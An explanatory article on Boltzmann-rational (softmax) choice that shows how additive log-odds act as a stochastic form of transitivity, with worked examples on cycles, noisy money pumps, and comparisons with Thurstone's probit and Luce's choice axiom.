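# Boltzmann-rational choice and the additivity of log-odds as a stochastic form of transitivity

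## What is Boltzmann-rational choice between two options?

Boltzmann-rational choice is a model of a chooser who is more likely to pick better options but doesn't always pick the best one. Each option has a numerical score, and the probability of choosing it is proportional to the exponential of that score. Large differences in score therefore make the choice nearly certain, while small ones make it close to a coin toss. Economists call this rule multinomial logit, and machine learning researchers usually call it softmax. Researchers use the model to predict choices from known scores and to estimate a chooser's scores from recorded choices.

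Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls Boltzmann-rational choice the default model of stochastic (partly random) choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take. Its uses there include modelling human behaviour and fitting preference models to people's judgements of AI outputs. The model developed alongside an older account of choice without randomness, which supplies most of its vocabulary.

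### Exact preference

The older account starts from a relation between options, "at least as good as", which must be complete and transitive. The relation is complete if, for any two options a and b, the chooser holds a to be at least as good as b, b to be at least as good as a, or both. It is transitive if, whenever a is at least as good as b and b is at least as good as c, a is also at least as good as c.

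The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states that a finite set of options has a utility function u, with u(a) ≥ u(b) exactly when a is at least as good as b, if and only if the relation "at least as good as" is complete and transitive. One way to build u is to let u(a) be the number of options that a is at least as good as, including a itself. If a is at least as good as b, then by transitivity a is also at least as good as every option counted for b, so u(a) ≥ u(b). If a is strictly better than b, then u(a) > u(b), because a is counted for a but not for b. Conversely, ≥ on numbers is complete and transitive, so any relation that u represents must be too.

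*Choice, Preferences and Utility* (Dean, 2015) gives the smallest example of a failure of transitivity, in which a person picks a over b, b over c, and c over a. No utility function can represent these choices, because it would need u(a) > u(b) > u(c) > u(a). The usual argument that such a person is irrational is the money pump. Someone who holds a will pay a little to swap it for c, then swap c for b and b for a, ending with the original option and less money.

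Some philosophers do not accept that rational preferences must be transitive. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, speed may be the salient feature when comparing one pair of cars, safety for the next pair and beauty for the third. These philosophers see no reason why the three preferences should then be transitive. John Broome replies that the desirability of a fully described option cannot depend on what it is compared with.

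The utilities in the theorem represent only the order of the options. If 1, 2 and 3 represent a ranking, so do 1, 2 and 1,000, so the differences between utilities don't measure how much better one option is than another. Averages are also meaningless on such a scale. Utilities of 2 and 4 have a higher average (3) than utilities of 0 and 5 (2.5), but raising the 5 to 10 keeps the order the same and makes the second average higher (5). John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived meaningful differences in utility from preferences between lotteries. When choice is noisy, such differences can also be derived from how often one option is chosen over another.

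### The same question, different answers

People who face the same choice twice often choose differently. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone started from the observation that someone who compares the same two weights or handwriting samples several times does not give the same answer each time.

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, measured how common this is using choices between small monetary lotteries. When they spread three repetitions of a question across the experiment without announcing them, 90% of participants changed their answer on at least one question. 71% did so even when the repetitions came in a row and were announced in advance. Nearly all the switching occurred on questions where neither lottery was clearly better.

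A theorist using an exact theory can easily explain changing choices by assuming that the person was indifferent. But Dean points out that if theorists may assume indifference freely, every possible pattern of choices fits some complete and transitive preference, since a person indifferent between everything may pick anything. Indifference also doesn't explain why someone would pick option a three times in four rather than half the time. For choices that change from time to time, Dean suggests modelling their distribution.

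Agranov and Ortoleva group explanations of switching into families. In random utility models, the ranking shifts with mood or information, and the person follows the current one. In models of bounded rationality, the ranking is fixed but the person can misread it, for instance by accumulating noisy evidence until it crosses a threshold. In models of deliberate randomisation, the person switches on purpose, as a hedge. They favour deliberate randomisation for their own data, partly because so many participants switched when a question was repeated back to back, and partly because 29% of participants chose at least once to pay a small fee to have a coin flip decide.

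In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) dispute that reading. They point out that the hard questions in the earlier design all had very small utility differences and the easy ones had large differences, with none in between, so the data could not separate hard questions from questions whose options were close in value. Their first experiment used 57 lottery pairs. They estimated each participant's utilities from 20 pairs and tested the estimates on the other 37, most of which had intermediate utility differences. Participants chose less consistently as the difference shrank. When a third experiment charged for the coin flip, participants took it 4.5% of the time, and 165 of 221 never took it.

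The dispute over causes is still open, but a modeller can use the Boltzmann rule without settling it, because the rule describes only how often each option is chosen. It assumes that these frequencies follow the gap in value, and the results of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give that assumption some support. The results do not single out the exponential form, because many other formulas also make choices noisier when the options are close in value.

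### Probability, odds and log-odds

Write p(a,b) for the pairwise choice probability, the probability that the chooser takes a when only a and b are on offer. The chooser must take one of them, so p(a,b) + p(b,a) = 1. The odds of a over b are the ratio p(a,b) / p(b,a). The log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of the odds:

L(a,b) = ln( p(a,b) / p(b,a) )

| p(a,b) | Odds of a over b | L(a,b) |
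|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 |

Log-odds are positive when the chooser takes a more often than b, and swapping the two options changes only the sign: L(b,a) = −L(a,b). The same change in probability changes the log-odds more near 0 or 1 than near 50%. Going from 50% to 75% triples the odds, and so does going from 75% to 90%, so the two steps are equal in log-odds. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies the odds by 11, which is a larger step than either. A probability of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds.

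These probabilities measure how consistently one option is chosen over another, not whether the choice is correct. A p(a,b) of 90% means that a is chosen over b 90% of the time, whether or not it should be. Thurstone states explicitly in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that where no external standard exists, the proportions count similar judgements rather than correct ones.

### The Boltzmann rule

Give every option x a score u(x). A Boltzmann-rational chooser takes option a with probability

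P(a) = exp(β u(a)) / Σ exp(β u(x))

where the sum runs over all the options on offer and β is a number, zero or larger, that sets how sharply choice follows the scores. With only a and b on offer, the sum has two terms. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(β u(a)) gives

p(a,b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (u(a) − u(b))))

which is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve, of β times the score difference. The probability depends on the two scores only through the gap between them. In log-odds the curve straightens out completely:

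L(a,b) = β (u(a) − u(b))

Boltzmann-rational choice between two options is the Bradley-Terry model, the standard statistical model for paired comparisons. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) gives each option a positive strength π, so that the probability of choosing a over b is π(a) / (π(a) + π(b)). This equals the Boltzmann form when π(a) = exp(β u(a)) for every option a.

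A larger β makes the chooser more likely to take the higher-scoring option. When a scores one point more than the other option, the chooser takes a 62% of the time at β = 0.5, 88% at β = 2 and 99.3% at β = 5. At β = 0 the scores make no difference, and the chooser takes each option with probability 50%. As β grows without limit, the chooser approaches exact maximisation, so the older account is a limiting case, except that tied options stay at 50% whatever β is.

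Choice data cannot separate β from the units of the scores. A gap of one at β = 2 and a gap of two at β = 1 predict the same behaviour, so statisticians usually set β to 1 and rescale the scores to match. Adding the same constant to every score also changes nothing. Once β is set, choice probabilities reveal the size of the gaps between scores, whereas ordinal utilities give only their order. If three options have scores 0, 1 and 2, and the top score is raised to 10, an exact maximiser behaves just as before. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 goes from choosing the top option over the middle one 73% of the time to choosing it more than 99.9% of the time.

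For a single pair, the model can fit any choice probability strictly between 0 and 1, because some score gap produces it. Adding a third option gives three pairs and three log-odds but only two independent score gaps, so L(a,c) must equal L(a,b) + L(b,c).

A Boltzmann-rational chooser sometimes takes the worse option. With β = 1 and a gap of one point between the scores, it takes the lower-scored option 27% of the time, and so loses an average of 0.27 points per choice compared with always taking the better one. It is rational in the minimal sense that it is always more likely to take a better option than a worse one, a property Pitis calls monotonicity. Some authors use the rule only to describe how people choose, but Pitis also defends it as a way that an artificial agent should choose.

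### Where the model came from

Several people developed the formula before it got its present name. In Thurstone's 1927 model, each option produces a fluctuating impression on a mental scale, with normally distributed noise, and the observer picks whichever impression is higher at that moment. Ernst Zermelo published the logistic version in 1928 as a way to rate chess players. Hamilton and colleagues describe a lull of about 25 years before Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered Zermelo's model in 1952, and it is now named after them. In 1959, Duncan Luce derived the same formula from the principle, now known as Luce's choice axiom, that the odds between two options do not depend on what other options are available. Applied to a set of two, this principle yields the Bradley-Terry model. The name Boltzmann comes from statistical mechanics, where a system in equilibrium at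 absolute temperature T occupies a state of energy E with a frequency proportional to exp(−E/kT), and k is Boltzmann's constant. Replacing −E with the score and 1/kT with β gives the choice rule. Some authors therefore call 1/β the temperature, since choices become more random as it rises.

### One chooser or many

A choice probability can be the long-run frequency with which one person chooses a over b in repeated trials, or the share of a population that chooses a over b when each member chooses once. The formula is the same in both cases.

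Suppose 75 out of 100 people pick a over b. Each person might have a 75% chance of picking a, or 75 people might always pick a while the other 25 always pick b. In both cases p(a,b) = 75% and L(a,b) = 1.10, so we can't distinguish them from one answer per person. We can by asking everyone the same question again, because about 37 or 38 people should change their answer in the first case and nobody should in the second. The log-odds measure how noisy each person's choices are in the first case, and how much people disagree with each other in the second.

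Thurstone made this distinction in 1927. His Case I covers a single observer who judges each pair many times. Case II applies the same equation to a group in which each person judges each pair once. He warned that this extension is an assumption, probably safe for lifted weights but less certain for handwriting or English composition. For practical purposes, he would still make the assumption for handwriting and composition, provided that "the group is not split in some curious way".

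The single-chooser reading requires asking each person the same question many times. With three repetitions, as in the experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva, one person's choice frequency for a pair can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and the log-odds are infinite at 0 and 1. With more repetitions, people remember their earlier answers, so Luce and others advised experimenters to space the repetitions widely and to keep participants unaware of them. Pooling answers across people requires far fewer trials per person, but the result describes the group, and a score fitted to it need not describe any member's values.

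## In what sense is adding log-odds a form of transitivity?

Someone who prefers a to b and b to c must, by exact transitivity, prefer a to c. A Boltzmann-rational chooser obeys a numerical version of this rule:

L(a,c) = L(a,b) + L(b,c)

A chooser satisfies logit additivity if, for any three options a, b and c, the log-odds of choosing a over b plus the log-odds of choosing b over c equal the log-odds of choosing a over c. Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, so if the odds are 3 to 1 for a over b and 2 to 1 for b over c, they must be 6 to 1 for a over c.

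| Pair | Odds | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 3 to 1 | 0.750 | 1.10 |
| b over c | 2 to 1 | 0.667 | 0.69 |
| a over c | 6 to 1 | 0.857 | 1.79 |

The equation is a much stronger condition than exact transitivity. If the odds for a over c were 4 to 1, the chooser would still usually take a over b, b over c and a over c, so the three options would have a clear order. But additivity would fail, because it requires odds of exactly 6 to 1.

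Hamilton and colleagues trace the condition to a 1955 paper by I. J. Good, who called it the transitivity of odds. Good started from the intuition that if b beats c more often than b beats d, then a should beat c more often than a beats d. Multiplying odds is a simple way to guarantee this, but the intuition is weaker than the rule because it also holds in any model where the probability of winning rises with the gap between two scores.

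An argument Jech published in 1983 comes closer to inference by transitivity. Suppose nobody can compare a with c directly, so we compare each of them once with b. If a beats b and b beats c, we conclude that a beats c. If c beats b and b beats a, we conclude that c beats a. Any other pair of results is inconclusive. In the example, the results favour a with probability 0.75 × 0.667 = 1/2 and favour c with probability 0.25 × 0.333 = 1/12, which gives odds of 6 to 1. Jech claimed that this was the only correct way to compare teams that have not played each other, a claim that Hamilton and colleagues call a little bold. The argument gives the odds that an observer would infer from the two comparisons with b, but a chooser who compares a and c directly may have different odds.

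### One score per option

The theorem that links exact preference to utility functions has a counterpart for logit additivity. If every choice probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, logit additivity holds if and only if each option x can be given a score u(x) such that L(a,b) = u(a) − u(b) for every pair of options a and b.

To prove that additivity yields scores, pick any option r as a reference and define u(x) = L(x,r), with u(r) = 0. Additivity applied to a, r and b gives

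L(a,b) = L(a,r) + L(r,b)

Since L(r,b) = −L(b,r), this means that

L(a,b) = L(a,r) − L(b,r) = u(a) − u(b)

With c as the reference in the example, the scores are u(c) = 0, u(b) = 0.69 and u(a) = 1.79. The gap between a and b is 1.10, which matches the log-odds of a over b in the table.

Conversely, if every L(a,b) is a difference between two scores, u(a) − u(b), then L(a,b) + L(b,c) = u(a) − u(b) + u(b) − u(c) = u(a) − u(c) = L(a,c). The intermediate scores also cancel in longer chains, so the log-odds around any loop of options add up to zero.

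With β set to 1, the scores are unique up to an added constant. If another set of scores v gives the same log-odds, then v(a) − v(r) = L(a,r) = u(a) − u(r) for every option a, so v(a) = u(a) + (v(r) − u(r)). The term in brackets is the same for every a, so v is u plus a constant. For example, taking b rather than c as the reference lowers all three scores by 0.69 and leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Ordinal utilities are far less unique, because an order constrains only which of two numbers is larger, whereas additivity constrains the size of every gap.

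The proof used only triples that contain r. In *Cycle conditions for “Luce rationality”*, Rodrigues-Neto, Ryan and Taylor (2024) use this observation to count the equations a complete check requires. With n options there are n(n−1)(n−2)/6 triples, but it is enough to check the (n−1)(n−2)/2 triples that contain one fixed option, because the remaining equations follow from these by algebra. For six options this means checking 10 equations instead of 20, and for ten options 36 instead of 120.

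This saving requires knowing the choice probability for every pair. If the data cover only a with b, b with c, c with d and d with a, there is no complete triple to check, and the only remaining condition is that the four log-odds around the loop add up to zero. In general, the number of independent equations is the number of observed pairs, minus the number of options, plus the number of separate groups into which the comparisons divide the options. Each group also has its own arbitrary constant, so if nobody compares a cheese with a film, the scores of cheeses and films have no common zero.

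### Two opposite cycles

The same condition can be written with probabilities alone. Taking exponentials of both sides of the additivity equation gives

p(a,b)/p(b,a) × p(b,c)/p(c,b) = p(a,c)/p(c,a)

Multiplying out the denominators gives the product rule:

p(a,b) p(b,c) p(c,a) = p(a,c) p(c,b) p(b,a)

If the chooser answers once for each of the three pairs, and the answers are independent, there are eight possible sets of answers. Six of them rank the options from best to worst, and the other two are cycles: a over b, b over c and c over a, or the same three choices reversed. The left side of the product rule is the probability of the first cycle and the right side is the probability of its reverse, so the rule requires the two cycles to be equally likely.

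In the example, the left side is 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/7 = 1/14, and the right side is 6/7 × 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/14. This chooser gives cyclic answers in one round out of seven on average, although it satisfies additivity perfectly. Observing a single cycle is therefore no reason to conclude that the scores do not exist.

For an additive chooser, the two possible cycles have the same probability, q. The product of their probabilities, q², equals the product of p(1 − p) over the three pairs. Each p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, so q² is at most 1/64 and q is at most 1/8. An additive chooser's answers therefore form a cycle at most a quarter of the time, and exactly a quarter only when all three choices are fair coin tosses.

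In *Algorithmic Decision Processes*, Baldassi, Maccheroni and colleagues (2023) call the product rule "transitivity", reasoning that under the rule, intransitive answers come only from noise. A chooser whose cycles ran mostly in one direction would be systematically intransitive, and the rule excludes this. They expect any viable neural system to satisfy the rule, but they assume this in their model and do not test it.

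"Only from noise" is slightly generous, because whether the two cycles are equally likely depends on the kind of noise. Thurstone's model also gives each option one fixed value, but its noise is normally distributed. Fitted to the same first two probabilities, it gives odds of about 6.4 to 1 for a over c, so one cycle has a probability of 6.7% and the other 7.2%. This small difference comes entirely from noise around a fixed order. Equal cycle probabilities rule out a systematic direction, but slightly unequal ones don't necessarily mean that the underlying values are intransitive.

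### When some choices are certain

When a choice is certain, its log-odds are infinite, and the sum of plus infinity and minus infinity is undefined. Logit additivity therefore does not place a definite condition on a chooser who is certain about some pairs and unsure about others. The product rule still applies because it contains only probabilities, and Baldassi and colleagues prove its consequences.

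If the chooser is unsure between a and b and between b and c, it must also be unsure between a and c. If it always took a over c, then p(c,a) would be 0, so the left side of the product rule would be 0 while all three factors on the right would be positive. The same argument with the sides exchanged rules out always taking c over a. The options therefore fall into tiers, where choices between options in the same tier are noisy and choices between options in different tiers are certain.

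By the theorem, the product rule holds if and only if each option can be given two numbers, a tier w and a score v within that tier, that determine the choices as follows. The chooser always takes a over b if w(a) > w(b). If w(a) = w(b), its choices follow the Boltzmann rule, and the log-odds of choosing a over b are L(a,b) = v(a) − v(b).

For example, suppose someone takes coffee over tea three times in four, juice over water two times in three, and always a hot drink over a cold one. Then w separates the hot drinks from the cold ones, and v puts coffee 1.10 above tea and juice 0.69 above water. The gap in v between tea and juice has no meaning, because the choices show only that the person always takes tea over juice. As with ordinary utilities, any values of w that give the right order will do, while v is fixed within each tier up to an added constant.

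If all choices are certain, every tier contains a single option. Suppose that the chooser always takes a over b and b over c. Then p(c,b) and p(b,a) are 0, so the right side of the product rule is 0. On the left side, p(a,b) and p(b,c) are 1, so p(c,a) must be 0. The chooser therefore always takes a over c, which is exact transitivity. The most literal link between the two conditions is that the product rule gives exact transitivity when every probability is 0 or 1, and logit additivity when none is.

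The theorem also covers a chooser who already holds one option, the incumbent, and is more or less willing to give it up than we would expect from the scores. For each pair, Baldassi and colleagues multiply the probability of swapping by a factor that is the same in both directions. The factor appears once on each side of the product rule and cancels, so a status quo bias of this kind does not change the scores.

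Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues describe another extension, the generalised Luce model of Ahumada and Ülkü (2018) and Echenique and Saito (2019). In this model, an option that is never chosen need not be worse than the others, because the chooser may not have considered it. The corresponding condition applies only to loops in which every choice could have gone either way. Someone who always takes a over b, b over c and c over a therefore satisfies it, although this is the standard example of intransitivity. Whether the generalised condition still counts as a form of transitivity depends on whether "never chosen" means "worse" or "overlooked". Daniel McFadden thought in 1973 that the problem had little practical importance, since we cannot use data to distinguish a probability of zero from an extremely small one.

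### How exact transitivity follows from additivity

For a chooser whose probabilities all lie strictly between 0 and 1, exact transitivity still appears in two places.

Transitivity appears in the signs of the log-odds. L(a,b) is zero or positive exactly when the chooser takes a over b at least half the time. If L(a,b) and L(b,c) are both zero or positive, so is their sum, which by additivity is L(a,c). The relation "takes at least half the time" is therefore transitive, and the scores are a utility function for it. Theorists call this property weak stochastic transitivity, and *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) points out that it is just ordinary transitivity of that relation. Weak stochastic transitivity does not imply additivity. In the example, the relation would stay transitive if the chooser took a over c 51% or 99.9% of the time, but additivity requires 85.7%.

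Exact transitivity also appears in individual choices as the noise disappears. The log-odds are β times the score gaps, so raising β from 1 to 2 squares all the odds, and raising it to 5 takes their fifth power:

| β | a over b | b over c | a over c | Chance of a cycle in three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 6 to 1 | 14.3% |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 36 to 1 | 3.9% |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 32 to 1 | 7,776 to 1 | 0.025% |

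Additivity holds in every row, and the cycles become rarer from one row to the next. As β grows without limit, the cycles vanish and the chooser always ranks a first, b second and c third.

*Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2021) studies this limit as an effect of time. In its model, people don't know the value of each option at first, and their choices become less noisy as they deliberate longer. For example, suppose a person must pick one of four QR codes and earns a euro for every black square in it. The codes contain 229, 232, 242 and 248 black squares, so everyone would pick the last one if they could count them all. A person with only a few seconds has to guess from a sample and will sometimes pick another. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues asked three research assistants to count the squares, and even with ten minutes,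 each came back with different totals.

Given unlimited time, the person in the model picks only the best options, so their choices reveal nothing about the gaps between the codes. Additivity therefore carries more information than exact transitivity only while the person still makes mistakes.

### A money pump with noise

Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) apply the money-pump argument to people who violate transitivity systematically. But a noisy chooser produces some cycles by chance, which raises the question of whether additivity protects it from money pumps as transitivity protects an exact chooser.

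Suppose the chooser holds one of the three options. A trader offers one of the other two at random, and the chooser swaps with the pairwise probability. For instance, if the chooser holds b and is offered a, it swaps with probability p(a,b). The trader then makes another random offer, and so on.

In the long run, the additive chooser in the example holds a, b and c for shares of time in the ratio 6:2:1. With these shares, every swap is as frequent as its reverse. The chooser holds a for 6/9 of the time, the offer is then b half the time, and the chooser accepts b with probability 1/4, so swaps from a to b happen at a rate of 6/9 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/12 per offer. Swaps from b to a happen at a rate of 2/9 × 1/2 × 3/4, which is also 1/12. Similarly, the rate in each direction is 1/27 between b and c and 1/21 between a and c. The shares therefore stay constant, and there is no net movement round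 the loop.

These shares equal the Boltzmann probabilities for a single choice among all three options. Hamilton and colleagues describe the same process at a pub pool table where the winner stays on. If each match follows the Bradley-Terry model and the next opponent is picked at random, each player's share of time as champion is proportional to their strength.

The absence of circulation is a general property. The sequence of held options is a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. In 1936 Andrei Kolmogorov gave a test for whether such a chain is reversible, meaning that every movement is as frequent in the long run as its opposite. The chain passes if multiplying the probabilities of the steps round every loop gives the same result in both directions. In the swapping process, every step contains the same factor of 1/2 for the random offer, so these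 factors cancel and the test becomes the product rule.

Baldassi, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2020), in *Multialternative Neural Decision Processes*, prove that the swapping process is reversible if and only if the product rule holds. Some offers can be more likely than others, as long as the trader is as likely to offer y to a holder of x as x to a holder of y. Under the product rule, the long-run shares then don't depend on the offer probabilities.

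A chooser with p(a,b) = p(b,c) = p(c,a) = 2/3 violates the rule. (A group of people with consistent but different rankings can produce these figures.) The cycle a over b, b over c, c over a has probability 8/27, and its reverse has probability 1/27. In the swapping process, this chooser holds each option a third of the time, by symmetry, but it tends to move from a to c, from c to b and from b to a. On each offer, it steps in this direction with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 and in the opposite direction with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Its average net movement is 1/6 of a step per offer, so it completes a net three-step loop every 18 offers on average. If it always chose the more likely option, it would complete one every 6 offers.

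A trader can exploit the drift. Suppose the trader charges one cent for every swap in the direction of the drift and pays one cent for every swap the other way, amounts too small to affect the choices. In 18 offers, the cyclic chooser makes an average of six swaps with the drift and three against it, so the trader earns three cents on average. The trader earns nothing in the long run from an additive chooser. This holds for any prices where each swap costs as much as the reverse swap pays, because the payments in the two directions cancel. Hamilton and colleagues note that Strang, Abbott and Thomas (2022) call the product rule an "arbitrage free" condition.

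If a chooser has a drift, its choices can also be changed by controlling which options it compares. *Markov Stochastic Choice* (Valkanova, 2024) models shoppers who move their gaze between items by noisy pairwise comparisons and finally take the item they are looking at. A shop can make two items hard to compare by placing them far apart. Valkanova shows that, without time pressure, a shopper is unaffected by every such arrangement if and only if the shopper's process is reversible. In the example, preventing comparisons between a and c leaves the additive chooser's shares at 6:2:1 but changes the cyclic chooser's from equal to 4:2:1 in favour of a. Preventing a different comparison would give b or c the cyclic chooser's largest share instead, so the shop can decide which item this chooser takes most often.

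An additive chooser can still lose money to a trader who charges for swaps and never pays anything back, as in a classic money pump. If every swap costs one cent, the additive chooser in the example pays on about a third of all offers, because it keeps moving back and forth. A chooser that picks between any two of the three options by tossing a coin is also additive, with every log-odds equal to zero, and it swaps on half of all offers. The cyclic chooser also swaps on half of all offers, so a flat fee costs the two of them the same. The size of this loss depends mainly on how noisy the choices are. At β = 5, the additive chooser in the example accepts only about one offer in 230. Reluctance to swap also reduces the loss. If the chooser accepts every offer half as often, it pays half as much and the long-run shares stay the same.

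The trader can earn even more by choosing the offers instead of making them at random. If the chooser holds a, the trader offers c repeatedly until the chooser accepts, then does the same with b, and then with a. With the probabilities in the example, this takes 7 + 1.5 + 1.33 offers on average, so the chooser completes the loop and pays three fees in about ten offers. The opposite direction takes about eight. The cyclic chooser completes the loop in 4.5 offers if the trader goes in the direction that chooser tends to move. Additivity slows the trader down but does not prevent the loop, because any chooser who sometimes takes the worse option will eventually accept every swap.

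## Why log-odds rather than another scale?

Log-odds are one of many scales on which choice probabilities can add. Suppose a chooser takes a over b with probability F(u(a) − u(b)), where u gives each option's score and F is any continuous curve that rises from 0 to 1 and satisfies F(−x) = 1 − F(x). Applying the inverse of F to a choice probability gives back the score difference, and score differences add. Every model of this form therefore has its own additive scale. For the Boltzmann rule, F is the logistic function and its inverse is the logit. To justify log-odds, we need a reason to prefer this F to the others.

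### Thurstone's probit

The main rival is Thurstone's model, in which each option produces an impression consisting of a fixed score plus normally distributed noise. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) gives the formula

p(a,b) = Φ( (u(a) − u(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ(x) is the standard deviation of the noise for option x. In the version known as Case V, every option is equally noisy. The denominator is then the same for all pairs, and we can choose units in which it equals 1. Statisticians call the inverse of Φ the probit, so in Case V probits add.

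If a chooser picks a over b 75% of the time and b over c two thirds of the time, the probits are 0.674 and 0.431. These add up to 1.105, so Thurstone's model predicts that the chooser takes a over c 86.5% of the time. Adding log-odds instead gives 85.7%. Even an experimenter who knew the other two probabilities exactly would need about 7,000 choices between a and c to make this gap twice the standard error.

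Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, notes that Luce published a table in 1959 showing how little the logit and probit models differ on pairs. Thurstone chose the normal distribution tentatively and suggested trying others. The models diverge more when choices are nearly certain. If the chooser takes a over b and b over c 99% of the time each, the logit predicts that it takes c over a once in about 9,800 choices, and the probit predicts once in about 600,000. But careless answers are probably more common than either of these reversals, which makes such data hard to use for comparing the models.

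Dawkins's 1969 model gives a third prediction. Each option has a threshold, which is lower for better options, and the chooser's excitation level varies at random. If the level is above only one of the two thresholds, the chooser takes that option. If it is above both, the chooser tosses a coin, and if it is above neither, the chooser waits for another random level. In this model p(a,c) = 1 − 2 p(b,a) p(c,b) whenever the chooser takes a over b and b over c at least half the time. According to Yellott, all three models fit Dawkins's data very well.

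| Model | a over c | Cycle a over b, b over c, c over a | Reverse cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thurstone, Case V | 86.5% | 6.7% | 7.2% |
| Boltzmann | 85.7% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Dawkins | 83.3% | 8.3% | 6.9% |

The value order is a, b, c in every row, but the more frequent cycle runs in opposite directions in Thurstone's and Dawkins's models, so even the direction of the imbalance depends on the shape of the noise.

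The imbalance can also be large. With the same first two probabilities, p(a,c) can be anywhere between 75% and 100%, depending on F (strong stochastic transitivity sets the lower limit). Near 75%, the first cycle is almost twice as frequent as its reverse, and near 100% the first cycle almost never occurs. No F can reproduce a chooser who takes a over b, b over c and c over a more than half the time each, because the scores would have to form a cycle. That pattern would be much better evidence of intransitive values than unequal cycles alone.

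The imbalance still affects trading. If a trader makes random offers, as in the noisy money pump, Thurstone's chooser drifts slowly from a to b to c and back to a, completing a net loop about every 880 offers, compared with every 18 for the cyclic chooser whose three probabilities were all 2/3. Among models with one score per option and a fixed F, only the logit removes the drift for every set of scores. This is a reason to prefer it, although a trader would earn very little from the drift in this example.

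### Arguments that need only pairs

Good's transitivity of odds assumes that odds multiply, which is most of what we want to explain. The intuition behind it also holds in Thurstone's model, so it does not single out the logit.

Bühlmann and Huber gave a more informative argument in 1963, which Hamilton and colleagues present in terms of sports results. Suppose the teams' win totals are a sufficient statistic, meaning that once we know who played whom, they contain all the information in the results about the teams' strengths. Take three matches in which a beat b, b beat c and c beat a, and reverse all three results. Each team still has one win from these matches. Since the totals are unchanged, the two cycles must be equally likely whatever the teams' strengths are, which is the product rule.

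In Thurstone's model, win totals are not sufficient statistics for the teams' strengths, so it matters which opponents a team beat as well as how many. Whether this is a defect depends on how the model is used. The win totals in a league table capture all the evidence about strength only under the Bradley-Terry model, which real teams may not follow.

Henery (1986) and Joe (1988) reached the same formula from maximum entropy. Entropy measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is, and they chose the most uncertain probabilities for which each team's expected number of wins equals its actual number. As p(a,b) rises, the entropy of that match changes at the rate ln( p(b,a) / p(a,b) ), which is −L(a,b). Raising p(a,b) also adds to a's expected wins and subtracts the same amount from b's. At the constrained maximum, the rate of entropy change must equal a multiplier for a's win total minus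 a multiplier for b's. L(a,b) is therefore a difference between two numbers, one for each team.

The result depends on the constraint as much as on entropy, because a different constraint would generally give different probabilities. Luce doubted that maximum entropy applied to choice at all. Entropy has a more direct role in a model by Matějka and McKay (2015), in which gathering information about the options lowers a person's utility in proportion to how much it reduces uncertainty. If the options look alike at the outset, the person's best strategy produces multinomial logit choices.

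Several of these arguments are not independent. When no choice is certain, multiplying odds, equally likely cycles, sufficient win totals and the absence of drift are all the same condition. Their agreement shows that the logit has many uses, but it gives someone who rejects one of them no reason to accept another.

### Luce's choice axiom

Luce's argument uses menus of any size. Write P(a from S) for the probability that the chooser takes a from menu S. His choice axiom states that, for any smaller menu B contained in A and any option a in B,

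P(a from A) = P(a from B) × P(B from A)

where P(B from A) is the probability that the choice from A falls somewhere in B. Narrowing the menu to B and then choosing from B must give the same result as choosing from A directly. Equivalently, the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on the menu.

The axiom leads to scores in one step. Let A contain all the options and define the strength of x as π(x) = P(x from A). For any smaller menu B, the axiom then gives

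P(a from B) = π(a) / Σ π(x)

where the sum runs over the options in B. If every strength is positive, its logarithm is a score, and this is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. For example, a chooser who takes a, b and c from a menu of three with probabilities 6/9, 2/9 and 1/9 must take a over b with probability 6/8 when c is unavailable.

When a, b and c are on the same menu, P(a)/P(b) times P(b)/P(c) equals P(a)/P(c) for any chooser, by arithmetic. Luce's axiom adds the substantive assumption that the odds between any two of the options stay the same when the third is withdrawn. The odds from the separate pairs must then multiply too. If people only ever choose between two options, the axiom has no content, because withdrawing one leaves no choice to make.

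Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) point out in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* that the standard results use the choice axiom when data cover every menu and the product rule when data cover every pair. Real datasets usually cover neither, so the two develop a characterisation for any collection of menus.

Some sensible choosers violate the axiom. Pitis gives the example of Thompson sampling, in which an agent randomly draws a value for each option from its beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw. Suppose that a is worth 2 or 5 and b is worth 0 or 4, with equal chances, and that c is worth 3 for certain. Between a and b, the agent picks a in three of the four equally likely cases. With c available, it picks a in two cases, b in one and c in one. The odds of a over b fall from 3:1 to 2:1 because the agent now picks c instead of a when it draws 2 for a and 0 for b.

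### From some score to a given value

Luce's axiom implies that there are scores for which log-odds add, but these need not be the values we had in mind. Sandomirskiy and Tamuz (2023), in *Decomposable Stochastic Choice*, point out that if the value of each option is already fixed, the axiom only requires choice probabilities to be proportional to some function of that value. For instance, someone might choose each sum of money with probability proportional to its amount. The odds would be 3 to 1 both for €6 over €2 and for €60 over €20. This person's log-odds add, but the score is the logarithm of the amount. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 whose score is the amount in euros would choose €6 over €2 with odds of about 55 to 1.

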